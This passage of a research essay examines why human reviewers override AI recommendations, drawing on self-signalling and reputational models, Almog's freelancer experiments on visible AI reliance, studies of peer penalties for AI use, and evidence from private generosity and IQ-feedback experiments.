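Reviewers should override often when decisions are trivial and less when the stakes are higher, because accuracy then matters more relative to self-image. If a mistake did half as much harm as in the example, all reviewers with a self-view of 50% would override, and only 40% of their answers would be right. But this prediction holds only if the value of a good self-view stays the same. A surgeon may be prouder of her judgement than a photo labeller is of his because more depends on it. If salience doubled along with the harm, the two effects would cancel and the override rate would not change.

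Bénabou and Henkel count professional capital as part of identity capital, so professional pride should increase overriding, though only the hedonic version of the model predicts this. Reminding reviewers of their training should have a similar effect by making their professional identity more salient. Almog thought that people don't usually associate labelling photographs with skill or intelligence, and expected stronger pressure in jobs more closely tied to cognitive ability. If that also applies to self-image, radiologists should protect theirs more than photo labellers do.

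The model does not predict a single effect of seniority. A consultant with twenty years' experience has more identity capital to defend than a trainee, but she may also be surer of her ability and so have less need to prove it. In the table, greater confidence alone lowers the override rate to zero, but greater confidence combined with twice the capital raises it to 100%. According to Bénabou and Henkel, believing oneself talented at an activity matters more to people who will have more chances to engage in it. A radiologist with thirty years of work ahead of her may therefore have more at stake than one who retires next spring, even though the older one has trained and practised for longer. Override rates could rise or fall with age, and neither result would count against the model unless researchers had also measured people's self-views and what they had invested in them.

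Threats to confidence offer a sharper test of whether people override because of overconfidence or self-signalling. Suppose a hospital tells its radiologists, correctly, that they missed several fractures last month. If overconfidence causes overrides, this news should make them accept the AI's advice more often. The self-signalling model predicts the same for radiologists who already doubted themselves, but it predicts that those who were very secure will override more often, because they now have something to prove. Bénabou and Henkel observe that people with the most insecure identities, such as recent converts to a religion, are often the most zealous in affirming them. The news would have to be mild, though. In the example, a fall in confidence from 90% to 80% raises the override rate from 0% to 100%, but a fall from 90% to 20% would raise it to only about 27%.

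### When the result comes back

In the model, people get no feedback after they act, and the man at the food bank never finds out whether he was right to go. But a reviewer may find out that she was wrong, as when a biopsy confirms a cancer that the AI had flagged and she had dismissed. One might expect such results to stop reviewers from overriding the AI for the sake of their image, since a person can hardly feel proud of having overruled it and been wrong.

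In the worked example, feedback on a single override makes almost no difference. If reviewers with a self-view of 50% learn and remember whether each override was right, poor reviewers override in about 32% of disagreements instead of 33%. Good reviewers are wrong in 55% of their overrides and poor ones in 65%, so one mistake is only weak evidence that a reviewer is poor. A reviewer would need about a hundred results to clearly distinguish a success rate of 35% from one of 45%. Feedback would work faster in a task where good and poor reviewers differed more.

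Many reviewers also get incomplete results. A judge who jails a defendant against an algorithm's advice never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Even with complete results, a reviewer may explain the bad ones away. Bénabou and Henkel discuss models in which people who overrate their ability take credit for successes and blame failures on something else. A radiologist could blame a missed tumour on a poor image, keep her opinion of herself and continue to override. Adding results to the model would therefore weaken the motive only if people saw enough of them and interpreted them fairly.

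### Hundreds of decisions instead of one

The model describes a single decision, but reviewers make many. Almog's participants each labelled fifty photographs, and in the video calls that covered their reliance on the AI, he reported that reliance as a percentage of rounds. A person judging herself may also think of a rate or a habit ("I usually go with my own reading") rather than any particular case.

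How often she assesses her own judgement makes a large difference. Suppose she has 25 disagreements in a session and assesses her judgement only once, at the end, with the same 0.4 at stake. By overriding every time, a poor reviewer would lose 7.5 right answers and a good one 1.25, both far more than the 0.4 at stake. A good reviewer could prove her ability by overriding twice. She would lose 0.1 right answers, while a poor reviewer who imitated her would lose 0.6, which is more than the image is worth to her. Image concerns would then have almost no effect on accuracy. The large losses in the worked example occur only if she reconsiders her ability after every disagreement, or cares much more about the assessment at the end.

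She could also choose which cases to override. In the example, a poor reviewer always loses 0.30 by overriding, but in real work the AI's advantage over her is large on some cases and small on others. If she will remember only how often she overrode, she can keep her own answer where the advantage is small and accept the AI's answer elsewhere. These overrides would reduce accuracy only slightly, and a researcher would find them hard to distinguish from honest disagreement.

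Suppose instead that each disagreement is a separate test and that she carries her self-view from one to the next, without looking ahead. She starts at 50%. If she overrides and forgets her doubts, her self-view rises to 75%. At that level everyone overrides, so she continues to override and learns nothing more. If she accepts the AI's answer and forgets, her self-view falls to zero and she never overrides again. Because of one early choice, two reviewers who started out alike can end up with one always overriding the AI and the other always accepting its answer.

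In *Self-Esteem, Moral Capital, and Wrongdoing*, Dal Bó and Terviö (2008) modelled a person who faces random temptations, such as bribes, over an unlimited period and gets self-esteem from believing that he is the type who resists. Under some conditions, resisting builds up "moral capital" and makes him more disposed to resist again, while giving in destroys it and leads to lasting wrongdoing. If the same holds for judgement, a reviewer who has accepted the AI's answers for weeks has less of a self-image to protect, so accepting the next one is easier. This would help explain why people who once resisted a system later approve its output without checking it, although fatigue and growing trust could produce the same change.

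Repetition also raises a more basic problem. With λ at 0.2, about nine reviewers in ten would remember their true state of mind at least once in ten decisions. If they retained what they learned, they would know their type and learn nothing more about it from an override. Someone who has read thousands of scans should have a fair idea of how good she is. Self-signalling can persist in such a job only if she forgets this as well as her particular doubts, or if her ability remains uncertain for another reason. A new AI system might create that uncertainty, because a radiologist may know how well she reads scans but not how well she spots the system's mistakes.

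### If reviewers value a different trait

The model does not specify which trait people care about. All the predictions so far assume that reviewers want to see themselves as good independent judges. Almog observes that image concerns could plausibly push people in either direction. A worker who always follows the AI may seem to be making little effort, but one who rarely follows it may seem unwilling to adapt to new technology.

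Suppose a reviewer prides herself on being open-minded. Accepting the AI's answer now supports her self-image, and she would rather forget an override. In the worked example, this removes the conflict between image and accuracy, because the AI is more likely than she is to be right in every disagreement. The conflict returns when she has good reason to think the AI is wrong. If she gives her own answer a 60% chance of being right and the AI's 35%, accepting the AI's answer lowers her chance of being right by 25 percentage points, but she may still accept it to avoid seeing herself as stubborn.

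Care for patients or defendants can have the same effect. A doctor who wants to see himself as careful may order a scan that an AI recommends but he thinks is unnecessary, because he would feel reckless if he refused. Another doctor may see care as checking everything personally and take pride in the errors he finds. These doctors could have the same skill, memory and concern for self-image and still respond to the same recommendation in opposite ways. To predict how a group of reviewers will behave, a researcher first has to find out what the reviewers think agreeing with the AI would reveal about them. In his later experiment, Almog developed a way to measure this using the feedback that workers receive on a job platform.

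## What happens when others can see how much a reviewer relies on AI

An override can improve a reviewer's self-image only after she forgets her own doubts. It can impress an employer more easily, because he never knew her doubts or her skill. Weitzner's *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* models this second case. Nobody in the model forgets anything, yet some workers still reject advice they know is better than their own judgement.

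### Why skilled workers cannot be the only ones who override

In Weitzner's model, a worker forecasts something with two possible outcomes, such as whether a firm will run short of cash next quarter. He forms his own opinion, sees an algorithm's forecast, and reports one of the two outcomes to his manager. The manager also sees the algorithm's forecast and later learns the outcome. Half of all workers are skilled, and each worker knows whether he is. Skilled workers are right more often than the algorithm, and unskilled workers less often. The worker cares only about how likely the manager thinks he is to be skilled, because his next wage depends on it.

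Without an algorithm, workers of both kinds report their most accurate forecast, because the manager can judge them only by whether they were right.

Once there is an algorithm, the firm would like skilled workers to report their own opinion and unskilled workers to repeat the algorithm's. Suppose everybody does this, and that skilled workers are right 90% of the time, the algorithm 70% and unskilled workers 60% (the numbers are invented). Only skilled workers ever override, so the manager is certain that anyone who overrides is skilled, even if their forecast turns out to be wrong. When the algorithm is correct, unskilled workers always go along with it and skilled workers do so 90% of the time, so the manager gives someone who goes along with it only a 0.9/(0.9 + 1) chance of being skilled, or 47%. An unskilled worker would therefore want to override every time, even when he agreed with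 the algorithm. But then the manager would be wrong to think that only skilled workers override, so the efficient arrangement cannot last.

Unskilled workers won't always report their own opinion either. If they did, overriding the algorithm would no longer signal skill, and the manager would go back to judging workers by their accuracy. An unskilled worker who disagreed with the algorithm would then prefer to repeat its forecast, which is more likely to be right.

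In equilibrium, unskilled workers override in some of their disagreements with the algorithm (78% in this example). An override that proves right leaves the manager 66% sure that the worker is skilled, compared with 57% for a correct forecast that matched the algorithm's. For wrong forecasts, the figures are 24% and 16%. Overriding therefore looks better whether the forecast proves right or wrong, and unskilled workers hold back only because they are right in just 39% of their disagreements. They need not decide at random, because Weitzner points out that the result is essentially the same if the quality of unskilled workers' information varies and the better-informed ones override.

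Workers override a less accurate algorithm more often. The table compares two algorithms used by the same workers.

| | Algorithm right 70% of the time | Algorithm right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Share of disagreements in which unskilled workers override | 78% | 46% |
| Accuracy of the workers' forecasts | 76.1% | 81.8% |
| Accuracy if unskilled workers never overrode | 80% | 87.5% |

An unskilled worker who disagrees with the weaker algorithm has a 39% chance of being right, compared with 21% for the stronger one, so he is less likely to embarrass himself by overriding the weaker one. Weitzner's second reason is that skilled workers disagree with a weak algorithm more often, so overriding it looks more like a sign of skill. In the equations, however, the whole effect comes from the first reason. The manager judges each forecast after seeing the outcome, and what he can then infer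 about skill from an override doesn't depend on how accurate the algorithm is.

The problem persists with a better algorithm. When the algorithm is right 85% of the time, unskilled workers override it less often than they override a weaker one, but each override reduces accuracy more, and the workers' forecasts are still less accurate than the algorithm's alone. In Weitzner's example, skilled workers are right 62% of the time, the algorithm 60% and unskilled workers 55%. Because these rates are so close, unskilled workers override the algorithm in more than 98% of disagreements, and overall accuracy is 58.5%.

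Weitzner cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists followed an algorithm less when they thought its forecast was more uncertain. That fits the model, but radiologists who cared only about their patients would do the same.

The model applies best to important, infrequent decisions. As Weitzner notes, a manager who sees hundreds of results will soon learn how good a worker is, whatever the worker does to impress him. The model also requires some workers to be better than the algorithm, as about one in ten of the judges in the pretrial study were. And the worker in the model doesn't care about being right for its own sake, whereas a doctor who wants her patient to recover has an additional reason to accept good advice.

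### How large a penalty changes the choice

Almog uses a simpler model, which takes the evaluator's attitude to AI as given and works out how a worker should respond. When the worker's answer differs from the AI's, he thinks his own is right with probability p, and the AI is right with probability κ. If nobody can see whether he switches, he should switch whenever p is below κ. If an evaluator can see it and thinks less of people who rely on AI, he should switch only when

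p < κ − π

The reliance penalty, π, is the number of marks the evaluator takes off for each extra percentage point of reliance, divided by the number she adds for each extra percentage point of accuracy. If she takes off one mark for reliance and adds five for accuracy, π is 0.2, or 20 percentage points.

Suppose the AI is right 85% of the time and π is 20 points. A worker who is 70% sure that a blurred animal is a dog would switch to the AI's "bear" in private. If the evaluator is watching, he keeps "dog", which lowers his chance of being right from 85% to 70%. Whether or not the evaluator is watching, a worker who is 90% sure keeps his answer and one who is 50% sure switches.

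If the evaluator instead admires people who use AI, π is negative, and the worker switches to the AI's answer even when he is more confident in his own. That also lowers accuracy, so in this model visibility is harmful whether the evaluator approves or disapproves of using AI.

The model also predicts that the extra overrides will come from disagreements where the worker was almost confident enough to keep his answer anyway, because overriding the AI in those cases reduces his accuracy the least.

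### The field experiment

Almog cites a study of court records by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which judges used algorithmic recommendations differently when they faced more public scrutiny. This suggests that visibility matters, but the study can't isolate its effect. The judges faced more scrutiny because they were coming up for re-election, which also changed their incentives.

Almog's experiment with 450 freelancers varied what an evaluator could see while keeping the incentives the same. He hired them in July 2025 through the online marketplace Upwork, under the company name BuildingAI. All lived in the United States and had done similar work before. The first job paid $10, and he told them that a hiring specialist's assessment would guide which 30% got a second job at $20. He fixed this share in advance so that workers would have less reason to fear that relying on the AI would help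 it replace them.

He randomly divided the workers into three groups of about 150. Workers in the private group knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. Those in the public group knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. The third group knew this too, and knew that Almog had assured the specialist that every candidate had a strong record on Upwork. All three groups learned that the specialist had instructions to pick the people who would be most accurate if they did the same task again with the same AI. Workers therefore had no obvious reason to think that independence would count in their favour.

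When the specialist could see how much they relied on the AI, workers still relied on it less, by 4.3 points over all rounds, and their final accuracy was 2.7 points lower. In rounds where the worker and the AI disagreed, the switching rate fell from 64% to 56%. The share of workers who ended up more accurate than the AI fell from 24.7% to 18.5%. The effects were similar across the fifty images, and Almog found no sign that they depended on gender, ethnicity, education or experience on the platform.

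A reviewer who knows someone is watching might look harder at the pictures or become more selective about which advice to accept. Workers whose reliance on AI was visible spent about two seconds (10%) longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They spent no extra time deciding whether to switch answers.

Almog also tested whether workers whose reliance was visible had become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In the private group, the AI's advice raised accuracy by 23.8 points. He then randomly reversed 14% of that group's switches, which lowered its reliance to the level of the other two groups. This cut the gain from the advice to 20.4 points, almost the same as the 20.3 points for workers with visible reliance, so their extra overrides were no better than random ones.

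This result also fits poorly with the threshold model. If workers had refused to switch only when nearly sure of their own answer, they should have lost less accuracy than by overriding at random. Perhaps their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, which is plausible with badly blurred pictures. Or they may have focused on how often they switched and paid little attention to which answers they kept. Either way, they did not limit the loss of accuracy by overriding only in close calls, as a reviewer guarding her image could in principle do.

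### When the evaluator already thinks well of the worker

Almog expected the reassurance given to the third group to reduce the effect. If workers avoid the AI because a stranger might take reliance as a sign of poor quality, they should worry less once the stranger has good reason to think well of them. He recorded this prediction before running the experiment, but it was wrong. Compared with the private group, reliance was 4.6 points lower in the reassured group and 4.0 points lower in the other public group, and chance could easily produce a gap that small between the two. Accuracy also fell by almost the same amount in each, 2.6 and 2.8 points respectively.

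The workers spent longer on the screen that contained the message, which suggests they read it. In a later questionnaire, many said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations and that they had used the AI less to try to meet those expectations.

Those comments fit a signalling model fairly well. A worker with a good reputation has less need to prove their ability but also risks losing more, so improving that reputation can make them rely on AI either more or less. In the worked example of self-signalling, raising a reviewer's self-view from 50% to 80% made her override more often, and she stopped only when she was nearly certain of her ability. A line about candidates' track records on Upwork is unlikely to make a specialist nearly certain of anyone's ability. The line also concerned candidates' general reliability, and they may have been worried about something more specific.

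### What workers thought their reliance would reveal

To find out what that worry was, Almog used the public feedback that employers leave on Upwork. After the task, he told workers that he would post feedback on their profiles, where future employers could read it, and let them choose one of three sentences to include. The sentences praised their hard work, skill at the task or confidence in their own judgement. He also told workers in the two public groups that the feedback would show whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

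| Sentence chosen | Feedback without AI use | Feedback with AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Hard work | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

The share who chose confidence more than doubled, although hard work was still the most popular choice. In the later questionnaire, workers rated how important it was to show each trait to employers. They put effort first and confidence last for work in general, but reversed the order for work that involved AI.

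The instructions probably account for some of the shift, because they told the public groups that heavy reliance might concern future employers and that the chosen sentence could help with this. The exercise therefore can't show whether workers would have worried without being prompted. It is better evidence of what worried them, since the instructions didn't name a trait. In Weitzner's model, the worker wants to look skilled, but these workers moved away from the sentence about skill and towards the one about trusting their own judgement, as if they thought an employer would value that trait in its own right.

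Almog never published the information about AI use. His university's ethics committee was concerned that it could harm the workers, so he asked them whether they wanted it included and promised to leave it out for everyone if anyone objected. About 30% of the workers objected.

### Did evaluators really mark people down?

After the first job, the hiring specialist scored each worker from 0 to 100, using only the information the worker had been led to expect. A worker's chance of a second job depended on how that score ranked within their group, and ranged from 22% for the lowest tenth to 40% for the highest. Almog does not report whether the specialist gave lower scores to people who relied more on the AI. The experiment therefore shows that workers acted as though they expected a penalty, but not whether they were right about this specialist.

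There is good evidence, however, about how the workers judged each other. Almog asked 93 people who had returned for the second job, all from the public groups, to score twenty of their fellow workers. They saw each person's accuracy and reliance on AI in the first job. Their bonus depended partly on how many images one of the twenty got right in the second job, and the higher they ranked someone, the more likely that person was to be selected. This gave them a financial reason to give the highest rankings to the workers they expected to be most accurate.

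On average, the evaluators added one point to a worker's score for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance. In the model's terms, π was about 0.36. Three extra switches to the AI's answer therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Because they had used the AI less, some workers ranked above others who were ten percentage points more accurate. When Almog analysed each evaluator separately, 70 of the 93 clearly responded to reliance, 69 of them negatively. The evaluators penalised reliance even though all of them had recently worked under the same kind of scrutiny.

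Marking people down for relying on the AI could be rational. An evaluator might expect someone who reached 80% mostly by eye to do better next time than someone who got there by switching to the AI's answers. That expectation would be right if light users of the AI did better in the second job than heavy users who had been equally accurate in the first. But the second job used the same AI, so the ability to work without it had little obvious value.

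We can also use the size of this penalty to check whether avoiding the AI was good strategy. Under their colleagues' scoring, workers whose reliance was visible would have lost 2.7 points for their lower accuracy and gained about 1.5 for relying on the AI less, a net loss of a little over one point. Even judges who penalised reliance on AI this heavily would have preferred the workers who kept using it. Relying on it less would have helped only if π had been at least 0.63. The workers might have expected the specialist to be that harsh, underestimated how many right answers they were giving up, or been thinking about something other than the second job.

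### When only embarrassment is at stake

Almog's companion experiment tests that third possibility, since it offered no second job. The 220 participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. Each received $7, plus $5 if their final answer to one randomly chosen image was correct. Half expected to have their use of the AI compared with the average by the person on a video call at the end.

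Almog made the calls himself from a neutral script, and participants only had to listen. The calls came after the images had been labelled, so only the expectation of the comparison could affect participants' choices. Those who expected it followed the AI in 39.5% of rounds, compared with 44% for those who didn't, and their final accuracy was 78.2% rather than 80.9%. For every ten additional times they kept their own answer, they got about six fewer right.

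Just before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a comparison said they felt uncomfortable about it, as did 27 of the 110 in the other group. Those who expected a comparison were also less likely to agree strongly that they had made good use of the AI (38 people, versus 55 in the other group). They hadn't yet heard how they had done, so some may have known that they were turning down advice they should have taken.

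The effects were almost the same size as on Upwork, where workers could gain a better-paid job. This suggests that embarrassment alone can influence people as much as a modest career incentive. The comparison is rough, though, because a face-to-face call is more personal than an anonymous profile, and the two groups differed in how much they used the AI to begin with.

Some participants may have guessed that the researchers disapproved of relying on the AI, because the researchers were reviewing how much people relied on it. Almog accepts that people may have responded to him as an authority figure, but he regards such social pressure as part of what he set out to study. Real reviewers also have to guess what their supervisors think of AI from what those supervisors choose to monitor.

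The effect on Prolific came almost entirely from participants who were not white. Expecting the comparison reduced their use of the AI by 9.6 points more than it did for white participants, who barely responded. Their accuracy also fell by about four points more. Asian participants used the AI most among those who expected no comparison and least among those who expected one. Almog suggests that some minority groups may be more sensitive to being judged, which would put them at a disadvantage in jobs where following AI advice is beneficial.

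The Upwork results don't support this, because workers there responded to visibility in much the same way whatever their ethnicity. That experiment had about twice as many participants, and more than 40% of each group belonged to an ethnic minority. The difference might be due to the setting, since the hiring specialist saw anonymous profiles, while Prolific participants knew a stranger would see their faces. It might equally be chance, because only about 84 of the Prolific participants were from minorities, and ethnicity was one of three characteristics Almog examined in an exploratory analysis.

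### How colleagues judge people who use AI

Unlike Bénabou and Tirole's papers, several recent studies give reason to think that agreeing with a machine reflects badly on a person, at least in other people's opinion.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 practising clinicians to read a description of a physician and rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 for a physician who used no AI, 4.99 for one who used generative AI only to verify a decision, and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for making decisions. The clinicians gave lower ratings to physicians who used AI even though, on average, they rated the technology slightly above the middle of the scale for improving accuracy.

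The physician who used AI for verification is the closest to a reviewer in an oversight loop, because she reached her own view and then compared it with the AI's. She still lost almost a full point. A radiologist whose hospital displays an AI reading on every scan may suffer less, since her colleagues can't assume she chose to use the software, though they could still notice how often she agreed with it.

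Office workers face similar judgements. eWeek reports that Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University ran four experiments with more than 4,400 people and found that observers judged workers more harshly if they had help from AI. The observers tended to attribute AI use to a lack of ability or motivation and to overlook the circumstances. According to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, people who use AI often seem less competent and less diligent even when it improves their performance. Such judgements would make a reviewer want to be seen overriding AI.

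The penalty appears among customers as well as colleagues. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people who saw fictional advertisements for family doctors rated those who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than those who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. Younger people reacted more strongly, so the stigma may not fade as patients who grew up with computers replace those who did not.

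The loss of standing can affect how much others help and trust a person. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* found that employees came to see colleagues who worked with AI as dependent on it, and gave them less help. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes thirteen experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, across different tasks and kinds of evaluator.

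Relying on AI may damage some people's reputations more than others'. SHRM's *Quick Hits August 11* summarises a study in which more than 1,000 engineers rated identical work as less competent when they believed AI had helped produce it. The penalty was 13% for women and 6% for men, and men who didn't use AI marked down women who did by 26%. Many women and older workers said they avoided AI to protect their reputations. If women expect a larger penalty, the threshold model predicts that visibility will reduce their reliance on AI more than men's. Almog found no such difference on Upwork, where the specialist saw no names. The two results are compatible if women expect a larger penalty only from evaluators who know they are women.

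Most of these studies compare someone who uses AI with someone who doesn't, and the AI often does much of the work. Observers may reasonably conclude that someone who had AI write a report put in less effort. That reasoning applies less well to a reviewer, who has to judge the case whether or not she agrees with the AI. The scores that Almog's workers gave each other are more direct evidence about oversight, because everyone they judged had worked with the same AI and the penalty for relying on it remained after accounting for differences in accuracy.

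The penalty also seems to depend on local attitudes. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that people were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a prominent project if the colleague had disclosed using AI. In companies that celebrate AI use, however, colleagues hardly ever thought AI users were lazy and rated them as more efficient than people who disclosed nothing. Atlassian sells workplace software and has an interest in this conclusion, and companies that celebrate AI may differ from others in many ways. Still, the pattern fits the idea that π reflects what a particular group believes about AI users. Almog suggests that something similar may explain a rare success among child protection workers, studied by Grimon and Mills. Managers encouraged the workers to consult an algorithm in team meetings and trained them to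 recognize what they knew that the algorithm didn't, which may have removed some of the stigma.

### Avoiding the advice altogether

A person who doesn't want to be seen relying on a tool can also decline to use it. Almog cites a theoretical paper by Dai and Singh (2020), *Conspicuous by Its Absence*, which shows how concern for reputation can lead experts to avoid useful diagnostic tests. Suppose that good doctors can recognise a certain illness by examining the patient, while weaker doctors need a scan to be sure. Ordering the scan then suggests that a doctor is weaker, so a doctor who isn't sure may skip it even though this puts the patient at risk.

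A reviewer who overrides the AI has at least seen its advice, and can change her mind if it reveals something she missed. Almog describes images on which many workers improved after looking again with the AI's suggestion in mind. A doctor who never asks for the AI's second reading sends her signal before any disagreement can arise, and gives up that chance to reconsider on every patient.

Reviewers can avoid the AI in this way wherever consulting it is optional and recorded. A radiologist who has to click a button to see the software's reading, and who knows that her department logs the clicks, may decide to work without it, and her record would then contain no overrides.

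## Do reviewers override to protect their image in their own eyes?

The self-signalling model predicts that some radiologists would override the AI to protect their self-image even if their hospital kept no record of how often they agreed with it. Research on generosity and intelligence tests gives good evidence that people protect their self-image in private. But direct tests of self-signalling have had mixed results, and no study found so far tests it cleanly among people who review AI advice.

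### What a clean test needs

A clean test can't have an audience. Keeping participants anonymous to each other isn't enough if the experimenter can still see who chose what. Bénabou and Henkel describe double-blind procedures, in which the experimenter can't link decisions or payments to particular people.

The test also needs two groups that face the same choice, but the choice should reflect on people's ability in only one group. Bénabou and Henkel call the other group a placebo condition. People who reject advice because they are confused or inattentive should do so equally in both groups, so their rejections won't affect the difference between the groups. Confusion is common even in simple experiments. Bénabou and Henkel cite a study by Koppel and colleagues in which 22% of participants misunderstood important aspects of a game about sharing money.

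Finally, the experimenter needs each reviewer's estimate, for every disagreement, of how likely her own answer and the AI's are to be correct. A reviewer who hears that a task measures good judgement may try harder or feel surer of her answers, and so override more often because she thinks she is right. With these estimates, the experimenter can separate such overrides from those made when the reviewer thinks the AI is more likely to be right.

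Those estimates also distinguish self-signalling from another way of protecting a self-image. A reviewer who has answered "dog" might persuade herself, before choosing, that "dog" is probably right, and then override the AI because she sincerely believes this. In Bénabou and Tirole's 2011 model, by contrast, she knows that the AI's "bear" is more likely to be right, and she overrides it because of what she will later conclude about herself.

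### What is left when reliance is private

Almog's Prolific experiment shows the effect of social image, because participants expected a researcher to go over their use of the AI on a video call. Almog called their concern "non-instrumental" because it had no effect on pay, which doesn't make it a concern about self-image. Self-image may also have contributed, since the comparison with the average would have told participants something about themselves, but the design can't separate the two.

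The groups whose reliance on the AI stayed private are more useful for this question. The table counts only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

| | Prolific | Upwork |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations refused when reliance was private | 21.3% | 36.0% |
| Recommendations refused when reliance was visible | 28.2% | 44.0% |
| Refusals added by visibility | 6.9 points | 8.0 points |
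| Share of refusals in the visible group due to visibility | 24% | 18% |

About four fifths of the refusals would therefore have happened even if reliance had stayed private. Self-image is only one possible reason for them.

Some of the private refusals were also right, but at most about a third, assuming that the AI was correct in exactly 85% of the rounds. In every 100 rounds, the private group on Upwork refused about 17 recommendations and got 79 answers right. They would have got 85 right by always switching, so they lost about six more correct answers by refusing than they saved. If they had saved more than six, they would have lost more than twelve, which would require more than 17 refusals. The same calculation for Prolific also gives a maximum of about a third.

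That leaves at least two thirds in which the person kept a wrong answer. In some of these the AI was wrong too, so the refusal made no difference. In others the person may have thought their own answer was more likely to be right. Almog did not record how confident people were in each answer, so we can't tell in how many of the private refusals the person rejected an answer they thought was more likely to be right.

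Both groups were also observed to some degree, since the hiring specialist still saw the Upwork workers' accuracy and everyone on Prolific had a video call. People working entirely alone might reject more or fewer recommendations than these groups did.

The gap between 21% and 36% is hard to interpret because the Upwork and Prolific groups differed in several ways. The Upwork freelancers had done similar work before, so they had more identity capital to defend, and the hedonic version of the model predicts that they would override more. But their first answers were also right more often (55% of the time, compared with 47% on Prolific), and they spent about seven seconds longer on each. They were also working for a second job rather than the $5 bonus offered on Prolific.

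### Evidence from private moral choices

Much of the evidence that people protect their self-image in private concerns generosity. Bénabou and Henkel describe an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) in which people chose between option A, which paid them $6, and option B, which paid them $5. When they knew that a stranger would get $1 under A and $5 under B, 74% chose B. In another version, they didn't know which option was better for the stranger but could find out for free by clicking a button. Only 56% clicked, and 87% of those who didn't click chose A.

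Someone who would give up a dollar so that a stranger gets four more should always click. People who don't click can take the extra dollar without having to see themselves as knowingly leaving someone else worse off. Psychologists and economists call this "moral wiggle room".

Only 32 people decided whether to click in the original experiment, but the result has held up well. Vu and colleagues reviewed 22 studies with 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided the information. Larson and Capra used a double-blind procedure, and 53% of their participants still avoided the information, so worry about what the experimenter thinks can't be the main reason.

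People might also leave the button alone because they are confused or not paying attention. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this with a placebo condition. They gave the chooser's $6 or $5 to a third person and kept everything else the same. The choice now affected only strangers' payoffs, so it couldn't show how selfish the chooser was, and people had no self-image to protect by staying ignorant. Fewer people avoided the information in this condition, but many still did. From the difference, Exley and Kessler estimated that self-image accounted for 19% to 34% of the avoidance in the original game. With data from 6,421 people, they concluded that image mattered, but much less than one might have expected.

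The placebo showed that self-image explained only part of the avoidance, and the same may be true of the private refusals of AI advice. If self-image explained the same share of those refusals, it would account for 4 to 7 of the 21 points on Prolific and 7 to 12 of the 36 on Upwork, about as much as visibility added. But there is no particular reason to expect the same share when the choice concerns competence instead of generosity.

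Another important difference is that people in the moral wiggle room game made money by staying ignorant, whereas a reviewer who makes a costly override gives something up. Some experiments do show people giving up money to protect a self-image. Bursztyn and colleagues offered Pakistani men about a fifth of a day's wage to anonymously tick a box expressing gratitude to the US government. Between a quarter and a third refused. Fewer refused when their answers were public, so the men weren't refusing for fear that others would find out they had ticked it. Bénabou and Henkel think the men refused to affirm their political identity to themselves. But some may have had no doubts about their identity and simply objected to the statement.

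### Bad news about ability

The evidence on ability comes mostly from experiments on how people respond to news about their intelligence. Eil and Rao (2011) and Möbius and colleagues (2022) gave people an IQ test, asked them to estimate how they ranked, and had them revise their estimates after each hint about their rank. In the experiment by Möbius and colleagues, each hint placed a person in the top or bottom half and was right 75% of the time. In both studies, people responded to good news roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but they changed their estimates too little after bad news. This asymmetry disappeared in placebo conditions where the news was about a robot's performance or a meaningless card task.

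An AI's disagreement is a similar kind of bad news. A photo labeller who has answered "dog" and then sees that the AI answered "bear" learns from a fairly reliable source that she is probably wrong. If she discounts this as people discounted the hints about their IQ, she will keep too many of her own answers even when nobody is watching. That would protect her self-image, but it isn't self-signalling, because she would override after coming to believe that she was right. A mistake on one blurred photo also reveals much less about her than her rank on an IQ test would, so she may have less reason to resist the news.

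Later studies suggest that the asymmetry depends on whether people expect to learn the truth. Coutts (2019) found no asymmetry among people who knew they would. Drobner (2022) found that people who didn't expect to learn their rank discounted bad news more than people who did. This makes sense if people enjoy a flattering belief for as long as it lasts. If the same is true of reviewers, we would expect them to resist an AI's disagreement most in jobs where they never find out who was right.

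Zimmermann (2020) found that people took good and bad news equally seriously right after hearing it. A month later, the good news still affected their estimates, but the bad news barely did. A reviewer who responds this way might accept the AI's answer on the day but forget over the following weeks how often it had corrected her.

Buser and colleagues (2018) gave people three different tests and found that those who discounted bad news on one did not reliably discount it on another. A hospital therefore couldn't expect a single test to identify the radiologists who would resist correction.

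### Direct tests of self-signalling

The experiments on generosity and IQ show that self-image matters, but most of them don't test whether people choose an act because of what they will later infer about themselves from it. A few studies have tried to test this by changing something that matters only to self-signallers, or more to them than to other people.

Grossman, in *Self-Signaling Versus Social-Signaling in Giving*, varied the chance that a person's decision about sharing money would take effect. If a generous choice has only a one-in-three chance of taking effect, it costs a third as much on average, but the giver can still take it as evidence of generosity. Someone who gives to think well of himself should therefore choose generously more often when that chance is lower. People did, but only slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. Grossman found stronger evidence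 that people gave to look generous to others.

Van der Weele and von Siemens (2014), in *Bracelets of Pride and Guilt*, tried to change what people would remember. They asked 122 students to divide €20 between themselves and the Red Cross's work in Syria. Each student had a cloth bracelet fastened to their wrist on arrival. Some knew the experimenter would cut it off as they left. The others knew they would have to wear it for two weeks as a private reminder, and show it intact to collect another €10. Students who had to keep the bracelet expected to think about the experiment more often, so they had more reason to make a donation they could be proud of. But they gave an average of €6.86, compared with €7.09 for the others.

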